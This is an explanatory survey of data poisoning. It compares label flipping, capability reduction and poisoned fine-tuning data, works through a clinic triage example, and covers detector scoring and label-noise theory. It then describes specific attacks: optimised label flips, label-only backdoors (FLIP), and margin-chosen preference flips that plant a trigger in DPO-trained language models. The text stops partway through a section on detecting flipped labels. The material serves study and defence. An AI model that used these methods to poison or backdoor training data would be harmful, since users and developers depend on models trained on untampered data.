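# Label flipping, capability reduction and poisoned fine-tuning data compared: what each attack aims at and how hard it is to detect

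## Three kinds of data poisoning and how to compare them

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Attacks outside the laboratory are harder to mount, but a few are on record. Spammers sent Gmail millions of emails in the hope of shifting its filter, and someone fed the malware-scanning service VirusTotal near-copies of a ransomware program until it misclassified the whole family. The attackers could influence the training data because both systems kept learning from new submissions after release.

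Discussions of data poisoning often mention three kinds: label flipping, capability reduction and poisoned fine-tuning data. Comparing them takes some care because the terms do not classify attacks by the same criterion.

### How a model learns, and when

In supervised learning every training example is a pair: an input $x$ and a label $y$, the answer attached to it. The label may be a class ("spam"), a score, or a mark showing which of two responses a person preferred. The model $f$ contains adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and training is a search for parameters that make the average penalty small:

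$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the model's answer departs from the label. The training program runs a batch of examples through the model, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a right label from a wrong one. Afterwards the developers measure accuracy on test examples kept out of training. If nobody has tampered with those examples, the result is the clean accuracy.

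Large language models are trained in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text, much of it scraped from the web. The label is whatever comes next in the text, so no annotator has to read it. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller dataset, such as example answers written by people or one organisation's records. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes fine-tuning as especially vulnerable because far less data is enough to change the model's behaviour at that stage.

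"Domain adaptation" has two meanings. For people who work with language models, it usually means fine-tuning a general model on a field's texts, such as medical or legal ones. In an older usage, it means adapting a model trained on one data source to another source with a different distribution. For example, a model trained on one hospital's notes may do badly at a second hospital where the patients are older and the staff use other abbreviations, so the developers adapt it, often with few or no labels from the new site. Both kinds of adaptation use new data, which an attacker can corrupt. In the older sense, the attacker can also corrupt the source data, and developers could mistake the damage for an effect of the differences between the two sites.

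### Three names that do not line up

Label flipping means replacing correct labels with wrong ones and leaving the inputs unchanged. Capability reduction means poisoning a model to make it worse, either at everything or at one chosen ability. Poisoning fine-tuning data means planting or altering examples in the small dataset used to adapt an existing model. One attack can be all three, because "label flipping" describes which part of the data changes, "capability reduction" describes the attacker's goal, and "fine-tuning poisoning" describes when the attack happens.

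Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a language model to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine". Its staff have labelled 2,000 old messages, and 50 of those describe what turned out to be sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Someone with access to the file changes 40 of the 50 sepsis labels from "urgent" to "routine". This attack belongs to all three categories. It is label flipping because only labels changed, capability reduction because the model loses its ability to recognise sepsis, and poisoned fine-tuning data because the changes were made in the data used for fine-tuning.

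The three can also occur separately. The 2008 spam attack described by Vassilev and colleagues used junk mail containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. Every message was correctly labeled "spam", but the filter began to block legitimate messages, so the attack reduced its capability without flipping any labels. An attacker can also poison fine-tuning data without reducing a model's capabilities. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses were enough to tilt a model's answers, including on subjects the examples didn't cover.

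Lists of attacks in the literature often mix categories. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists "data poisoning" and "harmful fine-tuning" as separate families, though harmful fine-tuning also works through training data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) ties label flipping to lower overall performance and contrasts it with backdoors, which leaves no place for the sepsis attack. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a cleaner arrangement in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sorting attacks once by what the attacker alters (labels, inputs or both) and separately by goal. Their survey includes a method that plants a backdoor by altering only labels, which would not fit a scheme that puts each attack in a single category.

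### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the damage they do. Availability poisoning degrades the model indiscriminately until it is nearly useless. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to misbehave when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Only backdoor poisoning requires the attacker to act again after training, because someone has to put the trigger into the input.

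The remaining term, clean-label poisoning, describes a limit on the attacker, who can supply inputs but can't choose their labels. Malware classifiers are the standard example, because anyone can upload a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus software then labels it. Clean-label poisoning can overlap with any of the other three terms, since an attacker under this limit may aim for general damage, a few chosen errors or a backdoor.

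Label flipping appears in the taxonomy under both availability and targeted poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker may have to flip a large percentage of the labels to wreck a model altogether, while several mislabeled examples are enough to change its answer on a few chosen inputs. They consider the targeted version so easy for anyone who controls the labels that researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting instead.

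The sepsis attack is an example of what the taxonomy calls subpopulation poisoning, a kind of targeted poisoning. The attacker picks a group of inputs with shared features and corrupts the model's answers for the whole group, using poisoned examples in proportion to the group's size. The attack has no trigger, and with text and tables it usually works by flipping labels. Task-level poisoning, which makes a language model misbehave whenever it does one particular task, is closely related. The taxonomy calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result for subpopulation poisoning. Availability attacks, by contrast, usually show up in the performance figures that developers already watch. How easy flipped labels are to detect therefore depends on the attacker's aim.

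### Data integrity is not the opposite of an integrity violation

The word "integrity" has two uses here. Data integrity is a property of a dataset. NIST's *data integrity* entry defines it as data not having been altered in an unauthorised manner. IEEE's *Data Integrity* page adds that the stored values should also be correct. IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* entry, in a drilling-industry glossary, quotes an industrial-control standard under which the term covers whether values stay constant but not whether their source is trustworthy. A contributor who submits a wrong label at the outset has altered nothing, so the dataset is still intact if integrity only means that the data are unaltered. In what follows, data integrity means that the data are both unaltered and correct.

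In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker commits an integrity violation by forcing a model to produce outputs that suit the attacker, and causes an availability breakdown by making the system unreliable for its users. If a vandal scrambles half the clinic's labels at random, the dataset loses its data integrity, but the attack counts as an availability attack. The sepsis attack also breaks data integrity, but it counts as an integrity violation. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, listing both integrity and availability as possible goals of data poisoning but only integrity as the goal of backdoors.

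### What to compare

The three names describe different aspects of an attack, so comparing them fairly requires asking the same questions about every attack. Six questions are enough for most purposes.

| Axis | What it covers | The sepsis attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | General damage, one lost ability, or an output the attacker chose | Sepsis messages come out as "routine" |
| Access needed | Labels, inputs or both; whether the attacker must also reach the deployed model | Permission to edit the label column, once |
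| Budget | Poisoned examples, as a count and as a share | 40 labels: 2% of the dataset, 80% of the sepsis cases |
| Trace in the data | What someone could find by examining the training set | Labels that contradict the symptoms; no odd wording |
| Trace in test scores | What someone could find by testing the trained model | A small dip overall, a collapse on sepsis |
| Innocent cause | The honest accident that would look the same | A badly briefed annotator |

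To illustrate the test-score row, suppose the clinic tests on 1,000 messages, 25 of them about sepsis. A model trained on the correct labels gets 940 right, including 24 of the 25 about sepsis. The poisoned model gets only 4 of those 25 right but does equally well on the rest. Its overall accuracy falls from 94% to 92%, a change that a different random seed might produce, while its accuracy on sepsis falls from 96% to 16%. The clinic would therefore see the attack in its test scores only if it computed a separate score for sepsis.

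A tool that finds wrong labels can't establish that an attacker caused them, because labels can also be wrong for innocent reasons, which people tend to overlook. One rule of thumb for telling the two apart comes from *AI Data Security*, guidance that US agencies issued jointly in May 2025. According to CPO Magazine, it distinguishes poisoning from data drift, the innocent ageing of a model as the world changes, on the basis that drift lowers accuracy slowly whereas poisoning produces sharper changes. That seems right for a clumsy attack on a system that retrains often. Otherwise pace is weak evidence, because an attacker can poison data slowly and a new annotation guideline can shift the scores overnight. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on industrial sensors that exploit the difficulty of telling drift from poisoning. Operators retrain the detector on recent readings to keep up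 with drift, and the attacker imitates a corrupted sensor during that period so that the detector learns to accept the bad readings.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose now that the clinic runs a detector over its 2,000 training messages, and that it flags 100 of them as suspicious. With hindsight the counts are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | 30 | 10 | 40 |
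| Correct label | 70 | 1,890 | 1,960 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector caught. It caught 30 of 40, or 75%. A false positive is a clean example that the detector flagged. It flagged 70 of the 1,960 clean examples, a false positive rate of 3.6%. (When the detector examines whole models instead of single examples, a false positive is a clean model flagged as poisoned.) Accuracy is useless here because the detector is right about 1,920 of the 2,000 messages, or 96%, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 98%.

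This is a decent result for the clinic, since a nurse can reread 100 messages in an afternoon. With the same recall and false positive rate on a million examples, 40 of them poisoned, the detector would still catch 30 but would also raise about 35,700 false alarms. The two rates therefore need to be reported together, and neither means much without knowing how rare the poisoned examples are.

Most detectors give every item a suspicion score, and a person chooses the threshold above which items are flagged. AUROC summarises such a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores above a randomly chosen clean one. The clinic's data contain 40 × 1,960 = 78,400 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.93 would mean that the detector orders about 72,900 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve,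 comes from an equivalent definition, the area under a plot of recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC averages over thresholds nobody would use, so a defender who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand examples should ask for the recall at that setting, which may be low even when AUROC is high.

### Why percentages from different papers do not rank

The main number reported for an attack is usually its attack success rate, the share of relevant inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Which inputs are relevant depends on the attack. For the sepsis attack they are messages about sepsis, and for a backdoor they are inputs containing the trigger. Some attacks on image classifiers target a single picture, so the rate is the share of repeated trials in which the whole attack worked. A drop in clean accuracy also means different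 things for different attacks, because a backdoor attacker hopes to avoid one, while an attacker who wants general damage is trying to cause one.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark first circulated in 2020, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) showed how much the rest of the experimental set-up matters. They first tested four published attacks on image classifiers under conditions close to those of the original experiments, with 100 trials for each attack. Then they tested all four under the same conditions. They trained a model on one image collection, then trained its final layer on 2,500 images from another, 25 of them poisoned. Each poisoned image could differ only slightly from its original.

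| Attack | Near-original set-up | Common test, attacker knows the model | Common test, model unknown to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% |

Feature collision and convex polytope each target a single image. They alter training images so that the model's numerical representations of them, in what is called feature space, lie close to the target's or surround it. The two backdoor attacks use a small patch as the trigger. In experiments that stay close to the original setups, feature collision ranks first and the hidden-trigger backdoor last. When the model is unknown, the hidden-trigger backdoor ranks first, but by a margin too small to mean much.

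Part of the gap arises because the original experiments reused the pre-training images for fine-tuning in what was described as transfer learning, so the model never encountered a new data source. Common training practices account for more of it. Adding random flips and crops to the training images, as most practitioners do, cut the success rate of feature collision to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. Mirroring the target picture cut feature collision's success rate to 7%. Some "clean-label" images also didn't match their labels, including a poisoned image of a cat that was no longer recognisable as one.

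These figures are weak evidence of how dangerous poisoning is today, because they come from image attacks that are several years old and don't flip labels. They also don't show that the attacks of the time were weak, since Bullseye Polytope, a newer method in the same benchmark, reached 85% when the attacker knew the model. The lesson about measurement still applies, especially to budgets. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend.

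Work on language models has since given a stronger reason to distrust percentages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that the number of poisoned documents an attack requires stays roughly fixed as the model and its clean data grow. If so, a falling percentage may reflect only a bigger dataset rather than a cleverer attack. Forty examples are 2% of the clinic's file but 0.004% of a million documents, so a budget should always be given as both a count and a percentage.

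Detectability is harder still to compare, because researchers have recorded so little about it. Fendley and colleagues gathered 65 papers on poisoning language models and extracted 34 traits from each. They found that some papers use "stealthiness" to mean that the poison is hard to detect, while others use it to mean that the poison makes up a small fraction of the data. For detectability, their own form records only whether researchers checked if people or an algorithm could spot the poison. It has a field for the defences tried but none for recall or false positives, so it can't show how often a defender would have succeeded.

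The review does contain one useful comparison, from a backdoor experiment it cites. An attacker who could change labels reached 90% success by poisoning 0.145% of the data. Keeping the labels correct makes the poisoned examples much harder to detect, but reaching the same success then took 1.5% of the data, about ten times as much. An attack that needs more poisoned data may therefore be harder to detect.

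The review also reports that nearly all the attacks tested against ONION, the most commonly tried defence, stayed effective. ONION looks for words whose removal makes a text more fluent, on the assumption that triggers are usually inserted clumsily. Even if it caught every inserted trigger, it would not help the clinic, because the 40 altered messages contain only the patients' own words.

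## Label flipping: how wrong labels change a model

The clinic's attacker put all 40 wrong labels on sepsis messages, and the model lost an ability as a result. If the attacker had scattered them at random over the 2,000 messages, about one would have landed on a sepsis message and the trained model would hardly have changed. The theory of label noise explains the difference.

### Why random flips do little harm

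Suppose there are two classes, and every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being wrong, whatever the example looks like. Angluin and Laird introduced this model in 1988. Let $e$ be a classifier's true error, the share of inputs it gets wrong. Its answer disagrees with the recorded label in two cases: either the classifier is wrong and the label is intact, or the classifier is right and the label is flipped. Adding the two probabilities gives the error that someone would measure on the noisy data:

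$$e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\,\eta \;=\; (1-2\eta)\,e+\eta$$

With a flip rate of 0.2 and a true error of 0.05, the measured error is 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23. A classifier with a true error of 0.10 has a measured error of 0.26, so it still ranks lower. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\eta$ is positive, so a classifier that beats another on the true labels also beats it on the noisy ones. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives this as the reason a learner can succeed by simply minimising its errors on noisy data.

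Telling two classifiers apart takes more data when labels are flipped. In the example, the gap between the two classifiers shrank from five points to three, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. A flip rate of 20% therefore requires about 2.8 times as many examples, and a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many. At exactly one half, the gap is zero and every classifier has a measured accuracy of 50%. Each label is then the toss of a fair coin, as *Learning in the Presence of Noise* puts it, and carries no information. Above one half, the order reverses, so the worst classifier has the highest measured accuracy.

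### Why chosen flips are different

The derivation assumed one flip rate for all examples. In the clinic's file the overall rate is 2%, but it is 80% among sepsis messages, so the factor $1-2\eta$ is −0.6 for them. A classifier that correctly calls all 50 sepsis messages urgent disagrees with 40 of their labels, while one that calls them all routine disagrees with only 10. If the model can tell sepsis messages from the rest, training will push it towards calling them routine. The attacker would have to flip more than 1,000 labels at random to get the same reversal.

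Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by how the examples open to tampering are chosen. Under noise, they are chosen at random, while a poisoner picks them within a budget. This difference matters more than whether anyone means harm. In malicious classification noise, which falls between the two, examples are exposed at random and an adversary then decides whether to flip the label of each exposed one. Diochnos shows that learning under this adversary takes no more data than learning under random flips, provided that some available classifier matches the true labels perfectly. If an adversary can pick the examples, a fairly modest budget can be enough to make the same learner catastrophically wrong.

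Which labels should an attacker pick? Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, made an early study of the question. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and a component called the kernel determines whether that boundary is straight or curved. They showed that someone who controls part of the training data can subvert the method, and proposed a correction to the kernel as a defence. A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote the attacker's problem down in full. With labels of +1 and −1, let $z_i=1$ mean that the attacker flips label $i$, so that the learner receives $y_i'=y_i(1-2z_i)$. The attacker solves

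$$\max_{z}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\ell\big(f_z(x),y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad f_z=\arg\min_f\;\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i'\big)+\lVert f\rVert^2,\qquad \sum_i c_i z_i\le C$$

This is one optimisation inside another. In the inner one, the learner fits the labels it receives, with a penalty $\lVert f\rVert^2$ on complicated classifiers and a constant $\gamma$ that balances the two. In the outer one, the attacker chooses flips that make the resulting classifier as bad as possible on the test data $T$, where flipping label $i$ uses up $c_i$ of a total allowance $C$. The two are hard to separate because every flip changes the classifier, and therefore how useful every other flip is. There are more than $7\times10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, far too many to try, and the three researchers abandoned an exhaustive search after a month. They instead used an approximation that looks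 for flipped labels that the original classifier fits very badly but a retrained one could fit well.

They compared it with three simpler strategies on ten real datasets. This selection shows what share of 200 training labels each strategy had to flip before the classifier did no better than guessing:

| Dataset and boundary | Random | Hard cases first | Clear cases first | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
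| Letters, curved | 31.0% | 84.4% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| Census income, curved | 31.5% | 74.9% | 18.8% | 12.0% |
| DNA, curved | 40.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| DNA, straight | 42.5% | 51.6% | 45.8% | 44.2% |

Mislabelling "hard cases", the examples close to the boundary where a careless but honest annotator would go wrong, did the least harm. Mislabelling clear cases did much more harm and needs no optimisation. The DNA rows show how much the result depends on the learner. With a straight boundary, the optimised attack did no better than random flips. Xiao and colleagues also attacked the corrected kernel from the year before, which withstood random flips but was still badly affected by chosen ones.

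The training sets were tiny, and the attacker knew both the data and the learning method. The number of flips needed also grew with the data. When the task was classifying letters with a curved boundary, the optimised attack needed about 8 flips out of 100 labels and about 36 out of 300. For the language-model backdoors mentioned earlier, a nearly fixed number of documents was enough at every size. This difference makes sense because flipped labels have to outweigh the correct ones to wreck a classifier, whereas a backdoor adds a response to a pattern absent from the clean data.

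### The Kearns–Li limit

How much corruption can any learner survive? Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once the rate of malicious examples reaches

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

To keep the error below 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. This limit applies to almost every class of classifiers, however much data and computing power the learner has.

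For example, suppose one kind of input, $u$, makes up 10% of honest examples, and nothing else in the data reveals which of two classes it belongs to. The adversary replaces 100 of 1,100 examples with cases of $u$ that have the wrong label. The remaining 1,000 honest examples include 100 cases of $u$ with the right label, so the training data now contains 200 cases of $u$, half with each label. More data won't help if the adversary replaces the same share of it, because the split stays even. The learner can only guess the label, and if it guesses wrong, it misclassifies every $u$, which is 10% of honest examples.

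The proof assumes a very strong attacker. Chance decides which examples the attacker controls, but the attacker can replace each with anything, including inputs that never occur naturally, and knows the right answers and the internal state of the learning algorithm. An attacker who can only flip labels can't create the extra copies of $u$. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) includes this restriction in its definition of adversarial label noise, which leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) likewise treats malicious noise, which affects inputs and labels, separately from noise in the labels alone. If chance exposes one example in eleven and the attacker can only flip its label, about nine in every hundred cases of $u$ get the wrong label, so the right label is still by far the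 more common. This is why learners can tolerate random flips at rates approaching one half, far above the limit in the proof.

An attacker who can choose the examples can flip fewer than 9.1% of the labels to the same effect, so that figure isn't a safe allowance. Flipping half the labels on $u$ also splits them evenly, needs no extra copies, and changes only 5% of the data. Sepsis messages are 2.5% of the clinic's file, so flipping the labels on 25 of them, or 1.25% of all labels, would already have left the learner without evidence either way.

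### Random flips and backdoors on the same images

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares random label flipping with a backdoor attack in a small experiment at Minot State University. The experiment used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Both datasets contain 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images in ten classes. Khan and Abusaqer trained logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both draw straight boundaries between classes, and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

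For the flipping attack they picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. Accuracy on clean test images came out as follows:

| Data and model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
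| Fashion, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion, linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
| Fashion, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

Logistic regression lost seven points of accuracy on MNIST at the highest flip rate, while the forest never lost a full point on either dataset. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here, because Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed and, with 2,000 test images, an accuracy near 84% has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. Chance probably explains why the forest did slightly better on clothing with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%.

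The losses are consistent with the noise formula, which describes averages over unlimited data. Under those conditions the best classifier stays best. With ten classes and evenly spread flips, the factor is $1-\tfrac{10}{9}\eta$, or about 0.78 at a flip rate of 20%, and because it is positive the ranking doesn't change. But logistic regression was fitting 7,850 parameters to 8,000 images, which gave it enough freedom to fit some of the wrong labels along with the right ones. The forest trains each tree on a different resample of the images, and scattered errors tend to cancel when the trees vote.

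For the backdoor they stamped a white square, three pixels wide, into the corner of the same shares of training images and relabelled those images as class 0. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate:

| Data and model | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.10% / 98.6% | 89.80% / 98.9% | 89.80% / 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 83.30% / 99.6% | 84.15% / 99.6% | 82.85% / 99.6% |
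| MNIST, random forest | 94.80% / 100% | 94.45% / 100% | 94.25% / 100% |
| Fashion, logistic regression | 82.30% / 96.7% | 82.50% / 98.8% | 82.00% / 98.7% |
| Fashion, linear SVM | 76.15% / 99.3% | 76.40% / 99.5% | 73.35% / 99.4% |
| Fashion, random forest | 84.55% / 99.2% | 83.85% / 100% | 84.45% / 100% |

The backdoor worked at least 96.7% of the time. It lowered clean accuracy by about a point or less, except in one case where the loss was 3.3 points. The forest was the easiest model to backdoor, even though random flips had little effect on it. Voting doesn't protect a forest when all the poisoned examples train its trees to make the same mistake.

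Khan and Abusaqer conclude that label flipping is easier to detect than a backdoor. That holds for labels flipped at random, the crudest form of the attack. The backdoor in their comparison also requires more access, because the attacker must edit images as well as labels and later get the white square into the model's inputs. The experiment doesn't show how few poisoned images a backdoor needs, since even the smallest number tested, 400, was nearly always enough.

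### What wrong labels can achieve

An attacker who controls only labels can try to raise a model's overall error, make it confuse one class with another, or plant a backdoor. The random flips raised overall error, and Xiao and colleagues' optimised flips do so with fewer changed labels. Raising overall error takes many flips, and attackers who can alter the inputs have other ways to do it.

Making a model confuse one class with another takes fewer wrong labels, because the attacker has to outweigh the correct labels only within one class. As in the sepsis attack, the damage also barely changes the overall score. The attack is harder to notice with some pairs of classes than with others. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a network on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. On test pictures carrying a faint pattern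 that the network had not been trained to respond to, it mistook 6.1% of dogs for cats but only 0.1% of trucks for deer. A developer might accept a few more dogs labelled as cats, but would be unlikely to accept a run of trucks labelled as deer.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that wrong labels alone can plant a backdoor, even though the trigger appears in none of the model's training pictures. Their attack, FLIP, works because a training picture affects a model only through the adjustment it causes to the parameters. If wrong labels on ordinary pictures cause nearly the same adjustments as pictures with the trigger would, the model ends up with nearly the same parameters.

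The attacker first trains a private model on conventionally poisoned pictures, which contain the trigger, and records how the model's parameters change. The attacker then searches for labels that would change the parameters in almost the same way when attached to the unaltered pictures. At first, these labels are graded, such as "70% truck, 30% deer". The attacker turns those that lean most strongly towards a wrong class into plain wrong labels, up to a limit on how many labels can be changed. The victim receives only the altered labels.

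Jha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They wanted the model to label trucks as deer whenever a trigger was present. One trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, and another was a change to three pixels.

| Labels flipped | Share | Success, wave | Success, three pixels | Clean accuracy, wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.4% |
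| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 3.3% | 92.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 6.0% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 10.8% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 21.2% | 90.7% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 29.9% | 89.9% |

The attack's success depends mostly on which labels are flipped. Relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer took about ten times as many flips as choosing the labels deliberately. The choice of trigger also matters, and a three-pixel trigger was hard to teach the model through labels alone.

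Dey and Islam reproduced the main result. With 1,500 flips, or 3% of the labels, the wave trigger succeeded 99.7% of the time over three runs. Clean accuracy was about three points lower than that of a model trained on correct labels, a drop that the white-square backdoors mostly avoided. Another trigger, small black-and-white corner patches, succeeded only 32.4% of the time in a single run, compared with the 99.9% that Jha and colleagues reported.

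Dey and Islam found that of the 1,500 flipped labels, 1,297 were on images of trucks and 1,209 were "deer", although the method requires neither pattern. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so flipping 3% of all labels changed about a quarter of the truck labels. The attack leaves the images intact, but the unnatural pattern in the labels could help an audit detect it.

To use FLIP, an attacker needs the training pictures and the means to train private models on them. Jha and colleagues used 50 such models for each attack. Knowing the victim's exact network matters less. With 1,500 flips, labels designed for one network gave 98% success on a larger, related network. Success fell to 40% when the victim took a large pre-trained network and trained only its last layer.

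Labels can come from another model as well as from crowdworkers. In distillation, a student model learns from the answers that a teacher model gives to clean inputs. Developers had regarded this as a way to remove backdoors, and when Jha and colleagues distilled a conventionally backdoored teacher, the trigger worked on the student only 0.2% of the time. However, a version of FLIP that keeps the graded labels did transfer the backdoor to the student. Graded labels are more useful to the attacker than plain ones because they can be distorted slightly across many pictures.

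### Flipped preferences

In training from human feedback, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Flipping the label swaps the preferred response $y_w$ with the rejected one $y_l$. In the older procedure, developers first train a reward model to predict these preferences, then use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, with the loss

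$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability before this training, and $\beta$ controls how closely $\pi_\theta$ must stay to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response.

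A flip reverses the sign of $m$, so training raises the probability of the response that the annotator should have rejected. It also changes the size of the pair's adjustment, which is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. For a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 2, this factor is 0.12, because the model has little left to learn from the pair. Flipping the label raises it to 0.88. The most damaging pairs to flip are therefore those that a cleanly trained model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Similarly, mislabelling clear cases hurt support vector machines more than mislabelling hard ones.

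Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, a paper at the AAAI conference, tested this with 42,537 preference pairs that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful. They trained three open models of about seven billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. In the backdoor version they flipped the label and also added a trigger to the end of the prompt. These are the ratings for Llama 2 when the trigger was present, after five passes through the data:

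| Share of pairs poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen by margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When pairs were chosen by margin, 0.5% of them, about 212, had as much effect as 4% chosen at random. At 0.1%, choosing by margin made no difference. Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast their DPO result with earlier work on PPO, in which a backdoor needed at least 4% of the data and picking pairs by reward difference did not help the attacker. They suspect that PPO's two stages of learning dampen the effect of well-chosen examples. A lower $\beta$ made DPO more vulnerable, because it lets the model move further from where it started.

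Flipping labels without changing the prompts was far less effective. On Mistral, even the best-chosen flips had to cover 25% of the pairs, more than 10,000 labels, to match flipping 50% at random. By the noise formula, random flips at 50% leave nothing to learn from the labels, so an attack that matches them cancels the safety training more than it reverses it. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider flipping 25% of the pairs impractical and conclude that developers should protect the prompts from tampering.

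The 0.5% figure therefore assumes an attacker who can edit prompts as well as labels, which an annotator choosing the better of two responses usually can't do. Choosing pairs by margin also requires a copy of the model trained on clean data, and the chosen pairs don't transfer well between models. The highest-ranked 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2's had almost nothing in common with either. An attacker who can't train a similar model has to use something closer to random selection. With the trigger in place, random selection needed about 4% of the pairs, or about 1,700, to reach the same harmfulness on Llama 2.

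## Finding flipped labels

Developers who audit training labels have to find the wrong ones without a correct set to check against. They give every example a suspicion score, then check or delete the examples with the highest scores. Dey and Islam break the task into three choices: the feature space in which to compare examples, the statistic that turns the comparison into a score, and the rule that uses the scores to decide which examples to delete.

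### Scoring a label

In feature space, each input $i$ is represented by a vector $f_i$, usually taken from a late layer of a neural network. Dey and Islam scale every vector to length 1, so the inner product $\langle f_i,f_j\rangle$ is largest when two inputs are most alike.

The simplest statistic is the share of an example's nearest neighbours that carry a different label:

$$d(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf{1}\big[\tilde y_j\neq\tilde y_i\big]$$

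Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ examples most similar to $i$, and $\tilde y$ is the recorded label, which may be wrong. The bracketed term is 1 when two labels differ and 0 when they match. If a picture labelled "cat" has five nearest neighbours, four labelled "dog" and one labelled "cat", its score is 4/5.

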